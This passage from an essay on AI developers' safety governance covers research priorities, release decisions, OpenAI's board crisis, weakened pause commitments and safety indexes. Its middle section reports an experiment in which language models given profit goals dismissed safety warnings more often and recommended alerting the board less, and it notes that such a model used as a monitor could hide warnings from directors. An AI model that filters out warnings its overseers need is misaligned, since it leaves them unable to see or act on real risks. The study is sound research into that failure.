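Strauss and colleagues examined the topics of safety research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI more than its volume. They used an AI model to sort 1,178 safety and reliability papers into eight categories, and searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while their attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or the errors and copyright claims that might get a company sued.

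Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives help explain this gap. If a company published evidence that its chatbot misled patients, it could lose customers and prompt regulation, and the patients' lawyers could cite the evidence against it. Alignment research carries less of this risk and can improve the product.

The figures fit this explanation but don't test it. Universities don't sell chatbots, yet only 6% of their papers covered the same subjects, barely more than the companies' 4%. Lack of data may explain the universities' low share, because only the companies can see how people use their models. But fashion among researchers could also have kept both shares low, and a keyword search would miss relevant papers that used different words. The companies may also study these risks without publishing the results. That would give their users some protection, but other developers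 and regulators would have to discover the same problems themselves.

### Language models under instructions to maximise profit

Companies increasingly ask AI models to read reports and decide which problems deserve a manager's attention. So (2026), in *The Profit Alignment Problem*, tested whether a profit goal changes those decisions. Eight language models from different companies played a financial assistant at a fictional manufacturer with $85 million in revenue. Each read one of three documents containing an ambiguous warning:

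- Safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters.
- The night shift was reporting several times as many near misses as other shifts.
- A chemical's test score fell exactly on the line between two hazard classes.

In every document So gave the models, an expert at the company offered a reassuring explanation. In some trials the models received only their role and the company's policies. In others they were also told to maximise profitability, in a paragraph that warned them against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. A third version added the costs of each mistake. So ran every combination 50 times, for 3,600 trials. A panel of three language models, one of them among the eight being tested, judged the answers.

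With the basic profit instruction, the share of answers that dismissed the warning rose by 6.8 percentage points. Recommendations to tell the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%, a drop of nearly one fifth. When the instruction described the costs on both sides, recommendations fell less, to 66.0%.

More than 99% of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the danger, with or without the profit goal. But the share that used the goal or other financial reasoning to dismiss the danger rose from 24.2% to 36.1%, and the share that used profit as a reason to act fell from 56.0% to 46.1%.

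The warnings about raising too many or too few problems were then removed, and other goals were tried on four of the models. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the goal had no effect.

| Goal given to the model | Change in dismissed warnings, in percentage points | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 | 0.003 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 | 0.003 |
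| Maximise profit | +8.3 | 0.011 |
| Use sound business judgment | +7.2 | 0.027 |
| Serve stakeholders | +6.4 | 0.051 |
| Pursue profit and safety | +6.4 | 0.051 |
| Use reasonable diligence | +6.1 | 0.062 |
| Pursue safety only | +0.6 | 0.93 |

The results for stakeholders and for profit with safety just miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so they are less certain. But they are close to the result for profit alone, which suggests that adding a social aim to a commercial one may not restore a model's caution. The results also weaken the claim that profit in particular is to blame, since an instruction to use sound business judgment had nearly the same effect.

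The effect varied widely between models. Under the basic profit instruction, the share of warnings dismissed rose by over 15 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but hardly changed for models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. All eight models are now old, so the results don't show how the best models of late 2026 would behave. However, the differences suggest that training can prevent the effect.

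A competent person could reasonably have judged the warnings either way, which is why So chose them. Dismissing a warning was therefore not necessarily a mistake. When a danger was obvious, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model reported it, whatever its goal. Human reviewers broadly agreed with the judging panel on a sample of 100 answers. The effect also appeared in another 1,800 trials set in five other industries, where it averaged 12 points. But all the companies were fictional, and no one could be hurt or fired because of a bad decision.

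The experiment tested AI models, not executives, so it is at most weak evidence of how a board responds to its stockholders. It is more directly relevant to developers that use their own models to monitor other models or summarise test results. If such a model had a commercial goal and filtered out a fifth of the doubtful cases, the directors could take every warning they received seriously and still miss an important one that the model had left out.

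## Evidence on whether governance changes release decisions

Developers keep most of their safety spending secret, but anyone can see when they release a model and whether they publish a safety report with it. Releases can therefore show whether a trust or a nonprofit board makes a company more careful than an ordinary corporation. Only about five American companies build frontier models, and each has made only a few disputed releases, so researchers have to judge the decisions one at a time rather than compare thousands of records as they did with coal mines.

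A decision to delay or restrict a model is good evidence that governance matters if it cost the company money, no law required it, and a company with a different structure chose otherwise in a similar position. Self-interest can explain a delay that cost nothing, any company would have made a delay the law required, and if an ordinary corporation also waited, the special structure made no visible difference. Who decided also matters, because a chief executive who chooses to wait might do so at any company he controlled, while a board or trust that overrules him is using a power that most companies' owners would never have given it.

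### The chatbots of 2022

Three companies had a capable chatbot by the summer of 2022. Google had built LaMDA but kept it from the public, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had cited the company's standards for safety and fairness. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude and, according to a 2024 TIME profile, held it back for more safety tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

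No law required AI developers to delay releasing chatbots, and those that waited fell behind when ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in two months and made OpenAI the market leader. But OpenAI released first even though it was the one governed by a nonprofit board. Helen Toner, a director of OpenAI when ChatGPT was released, said in 2024 that the board had learned of the release from Twitter.

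Google, an ordinary corporation, was one of the two companies that waited. It had commercial reasons to wait, since a chatbot that made things up could have hurt its reputation and its search advertising. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust did not exist until 2023, so the trust can't explain Anthropic's earlier caution.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

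On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power. Four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three directors who did not work for the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and within five days he had his job back. Toner and McCauley left the board.

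Altman's dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares, and no law required it. A board elected by investors would probably not have removed a chief executive at the height of his success. But the directors were not deciding whether to release a model. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded in March 2024 that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

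Trust and safety are harder to separate than the summary suggests. In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Directors can't oversee releases if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them, even if the charter gives them the authority to do so.

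The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* takes the reinstatement as a sign that OpenAI may already have moved far from its original commitments. The episode shows that a board with full legal authority can still lose to people the company can't replace, but it is weaker evidence that every such board would lose. The directors never explained their reasons in any detail, so employees had little cause to side with them. A board that could point to a dangerous model and a suppressed test result might have kept more of the staff on its side.

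### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that staff had rushed the safety tests of its successor, GPT-4o, into one week to meet a May launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's newer models had days for work that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

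OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, which is plausible because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon. But an automated test finds only what its designers thought to look for, and they probably wouldn't have thought of a danger that takes people two months to discover.

The timing of outside testing matters as well as its length. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, notes that OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The other eight developers did not disclose how their outside testing related to internal use, so their practice could be better or worse.

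Safety reports slipped at several companies in 2025:

- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short report on its tests about three weeks later. It described the first release as experimental.
- **OpenAI** released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
- **xAI** launched Grok 4 in July and published a report in late August.

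Google and OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that they would report publicly on significant new models. Elon Musk founded xAI as a benefit corporation with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to Gizmodo, but it had given up that legal form by the time of Grok 4. Within four months, an ordinary corporation (Google), a company controlled by a nonprofit (OpenAI) and a former benefit corporation (xAI) all fell short in much the same way.

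Anthropic published a long report on the day it released Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. That sets it apart from the others, but publishing a report on time costs little compared with delaying a model, so it is weak evidence that the company is willing to lose money. Since January 2026, California has required a report by the day of release, so publishing on time now shows only that a company is obeying the law.

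### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best evidence so far of costly restraint in a release. Anthropic's April 2026 system card, which reports the model's abilities and risks, describes what led to the release decision. Early in training, staff suspected that the model would be unusually capable. Before letting employees use it widely, they spent 24 hours reviewing whether it might damage the company's own systems, the first time they had held such a review. Employees got an early version on February 24. Testers then found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, the model found thousands of flaws, and some successful searches cost less than $50.

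Anthropic gave the model to a small group of partners for defensive work, a precaution that neither the law nor its own framework required. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new kinds of biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it made the model generally available.

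It is harder to establish how much revenue the restricted release cost Anthropic. The founders told investors that the company had given up "substantial revenue", but the system card contains no estimate. Figures that Mowshowitz reports allow a rough one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. Anthropic announced the restricted release on April 7 and put a model of the same class on general sale 63 days later. If selling Mythos to everyone would have raised revenue by between 2% and 10%, the delay cost between about $160 million and $800 million in sales.

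Both percentages are guesses, and the true loss may lie outside the range. If Anthropic was already selling all the computing power it had, a general release would have partly moved customers from one of its models to another. The restriction may also have offset some of the loss. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, suggested at the time that the restriction could benefit the company in the long run. A company preparing to sell shares gains from headlines about a model too powerful to release, and the partners who tried it were likely customers.

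The public version, Fable 5, came out on June 9 with safeguards that blocked help with hacking and with sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how quickly Anthropic had moved from finding no existing safeguard sufficient to a general release. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public. The filing could have hurried the launch, but a company that withholds a model until it has built better safeguards also ought to release it once they work. We can't tell from the dates alone which explanation is right.

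The case also lacks a good comparison, because no other developer was publicly known to have a model with similar hacking skills in April. Nobody can say what Google or Meta would have done with one. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex on general sale in February despite rating its hacking ability as high, but that model was much less capable than Mythos.

No published source credits the trust with the decision. The system card describes it as the company's own and mentions no role for the trust. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board only that month. They may have encouraged the executives to wait, but the founders would not have needed encouragement if they already wanted to.

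### Releases that the government restricted

In June 2026, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the version for approved partners) through an export-control order, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Neither case is evidence of voluntary restraint, because an ordinary corporation would also have had to obey the order and would have had the same reasons as OpenAI to agree to the request.

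Such restrictions are easy to mistake for a developer's own restraint, because the model is unavailable either way. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack essay written while Anthropic's models were still suspended, distinguishes the two. In a self-governed pause, a company stops building or releasing its next model, and does so before the release or before reaching a danger threshold it set in advance. The Commerce Department, by contrast, withdrew a model that customers were already using. The essay rejects the charge that Anthropic is a hypocrite, since the company had already made a real sacrifice for one of its safety positions that spring. Its concern is who would have the authority to stop work on the next model once Anthropic was a public company, and whether outsiders would notice if that authority was used.

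A measure of Anthropic's caution should therefore include the 63 days before June 9 but not the 19 days the order lasted. The order is weak evidence against the company's internal checks, which had cleared both models for release. It would be much stronger evidence if the government had shown that the models were unsafe, but officials cited national security and did not publish their reasoning.

### Promises to pause, and what rivals now excuse

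Release decisions also depend on the rules that developers write for themselves. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. Later versions assigned each model a safety level and required matching protections. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, no longer uses those levels for its danger thresholds. The company must instead publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models and explain how each model that is much more capable than earlier ones changes the assessment.

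The new policy also dropped Anthropic's promise to pause even if its competitors did not. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, the company will now only consider pausing, depending partly on what its rivals do. TIME reported that Anthropic would delay development if it both led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told the magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

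OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. The new version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

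The reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their promises, and that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the developers' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

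According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes slowing down conditional on the whole industry slowing down too, and warns investors that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research. There is a respectable argument for these clauses, since a pause by one company might do little more than change which company leads, and a promise to pause was never very believable if keeping it would ruin the company.

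But a rule that compares each release with what rivals already sell can let risk grow without limit. Suppose every developer may release a model that is 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one on the market. After 24 such releases, which the industry could easily make in two years, the most dangerous model is almost ten times as dangerous as at the start. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges which increases are meaningful.

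Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped grade the companies, says on the Future of Life Institute's website that developers now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description goes further than OpenAI's text, which still requires safeguards, but it does reflect that the companies gave up a promise to stop regardless of what anyone else did.

These revisions are among the clearest evidence that special governance structures do not stop companies from weakening their safety commitments. A PBC with a trust, a company controlled by a nonprofit and two ordinary corporations all weakened theirs. Anthropic's previous policy required the board to approve any change after consulting the trust, and no trustee has publicly objected to version 3.0. OpenAI revised its policy six months before its restructuring, so its new legal form can't have caused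 the change.

### What comparisons across the companies found

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares the legal structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with what they have done. The comparison is useful because the three describe their missions in nearly the same words but have different legal forms, and because OpenAI has changed its form over time. Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle any tension in favour of financial interest. She attributes this to the cost of the technology, which forces every developer to keep raising money from investors.

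The conclusion is too strong if it covers every decision. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two restrictions for the Pentagon put several billion dollars of revenue at risk, and withholding Mythos probably cost it something. Lévesque's narrower claim, that structure alone does not make a company follow its mission, fits the record much better, including OpenAI's shortened tests and the weaker promises of all three companies. In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of the report, Lévesque (2026) expects a stock market listing to weaken the incentive to put the mission first but also to give activists new tools, such as shareholder campaigns and securities disclosure rules.

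For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas. They graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4. Company structure is one of the indicators in the governance area, so a company with a trust gets some credit just for having one. The last column of this table therefore excludes governance and averages the published letter grades for the other five areas.

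| Company | Legal form | Overall score | Governance grade | Average of the other five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 | B | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.28 | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary corporation | 2.01 | C− | 2.0 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | 1.32 | D+ | 1.0 |
| xAI | Part of an ordinary corporation | 0.65 | F | 0.5 |

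The ranking matches legal form, with the two PBCs at the top, but the gaps between scores do not. Without the governance grades, Google DeepMind scores almost the same as OpenAI, a PBC, but a full point higher than Meta, even though Google DeepMind and Meta both belong to ordinary corporations whose founders control the votes. The other four companies, three from China and the French developer Mistral, scored between 0.33 and 0.88.

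The index has other limits. The experts chose their own weights and relied mostly on what companies disclose, which favours companies that write a lot. The institute campaigns for a pause, although it picked reviewers without conflicts of interest. The highest overall grade was a C+, but the grades cover a company's whole approach to safety, so a good one doesn't mean that the company ever gave up a profitable release.

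Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could improve a good deal by adopting practices already in use.

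The largest gap between common and best practice was in governance. Anthropic was the only company to describe in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored what companies promise, not how well those promises work or whether companies keep them. Their assessment also predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite. Their results support the view that Anthropic's written rules were better than its rivals', but an ordinary corporation could appoint a risk officer without changing its charter.

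### Other explanations for Anthropic's caution

If Anthropic is somewhat more careful than its competitors, its structure is only one possible reason. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety, and then designed a company to match their beliefs. Those beliefs could have produced both the trust and the decision on Mythos. Anthropic delayed the first Claude when the trust did not yet exist, which supports this explanation. But believing in the danger does not always make a company careful. Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and supported a strict California safety bill in 2024, yet xAI has the lowest score of the American companies.

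Anthropic also sells mainly to businesses, which dislike scandals. But Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses too, had the weakest framework of the twelve, and Mistral, which does much of its business with companies and governments, came last in the index. Such customers may favor cautious developers, but they don't seem to require caution from the developers they buy from.

Anthropic could also afford to wait. An $800 million loss would be about 0.6% of the money it had on hand by the autumn, though it probably had less in April. Money can't be the whole explanation either, since Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024 and still published its Gemini 2.5 Pro report late.

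Public attention may have mattered more for Mythos. Fortune revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak, so journalists and officials were watching before Anthropic announced it. A company under such scrutiny has a strong reason to look responsible. This explanation works less well for 2022, when few people outside Anthropic knew that Claude existed.

Five companies are too few to separate these causes. If legal form had no bearing on index scores, the two PBCs would still take the top two places by chance one time in ten. That is above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty, and no ranking of these five companies could meet it. The companies also differ in their founders, customers, wealth and publicity, so there are at least as many possible causes as companies. Better evidence would come from a change at a single company, for example if most of Anthropic's founders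 left and the trust had to decide about a dangerous model without them.

### Whether a trust or nonprofit board has stopped a release

As of December 2026, there is no public record of a trust or nonprofit board blocking the release of a frontier model. The Anthropic trust's only publicly known uses of its power are appointments. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive but did not stop a product. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

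Overseers can influence a release without vetoing it. An executive who expects an oversight committee to refuse a model may add safeguards before asking, and the public would then see the same ordinary launch as if the committee approved everything. LexBlog summarises a paper in which Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but responds to the wrong triggers. In his view, Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for profit-seeking companies that wanted to add a public purpose, while OpenAI used it to legitimise profit-seeking in an organisation that began with a mission.

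Developers could settle part of this question without revealing secrets by publishing how many releases their overseers reviewed in a year, how many they changed or delayed, and how long the delays lasted. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could check the figures.
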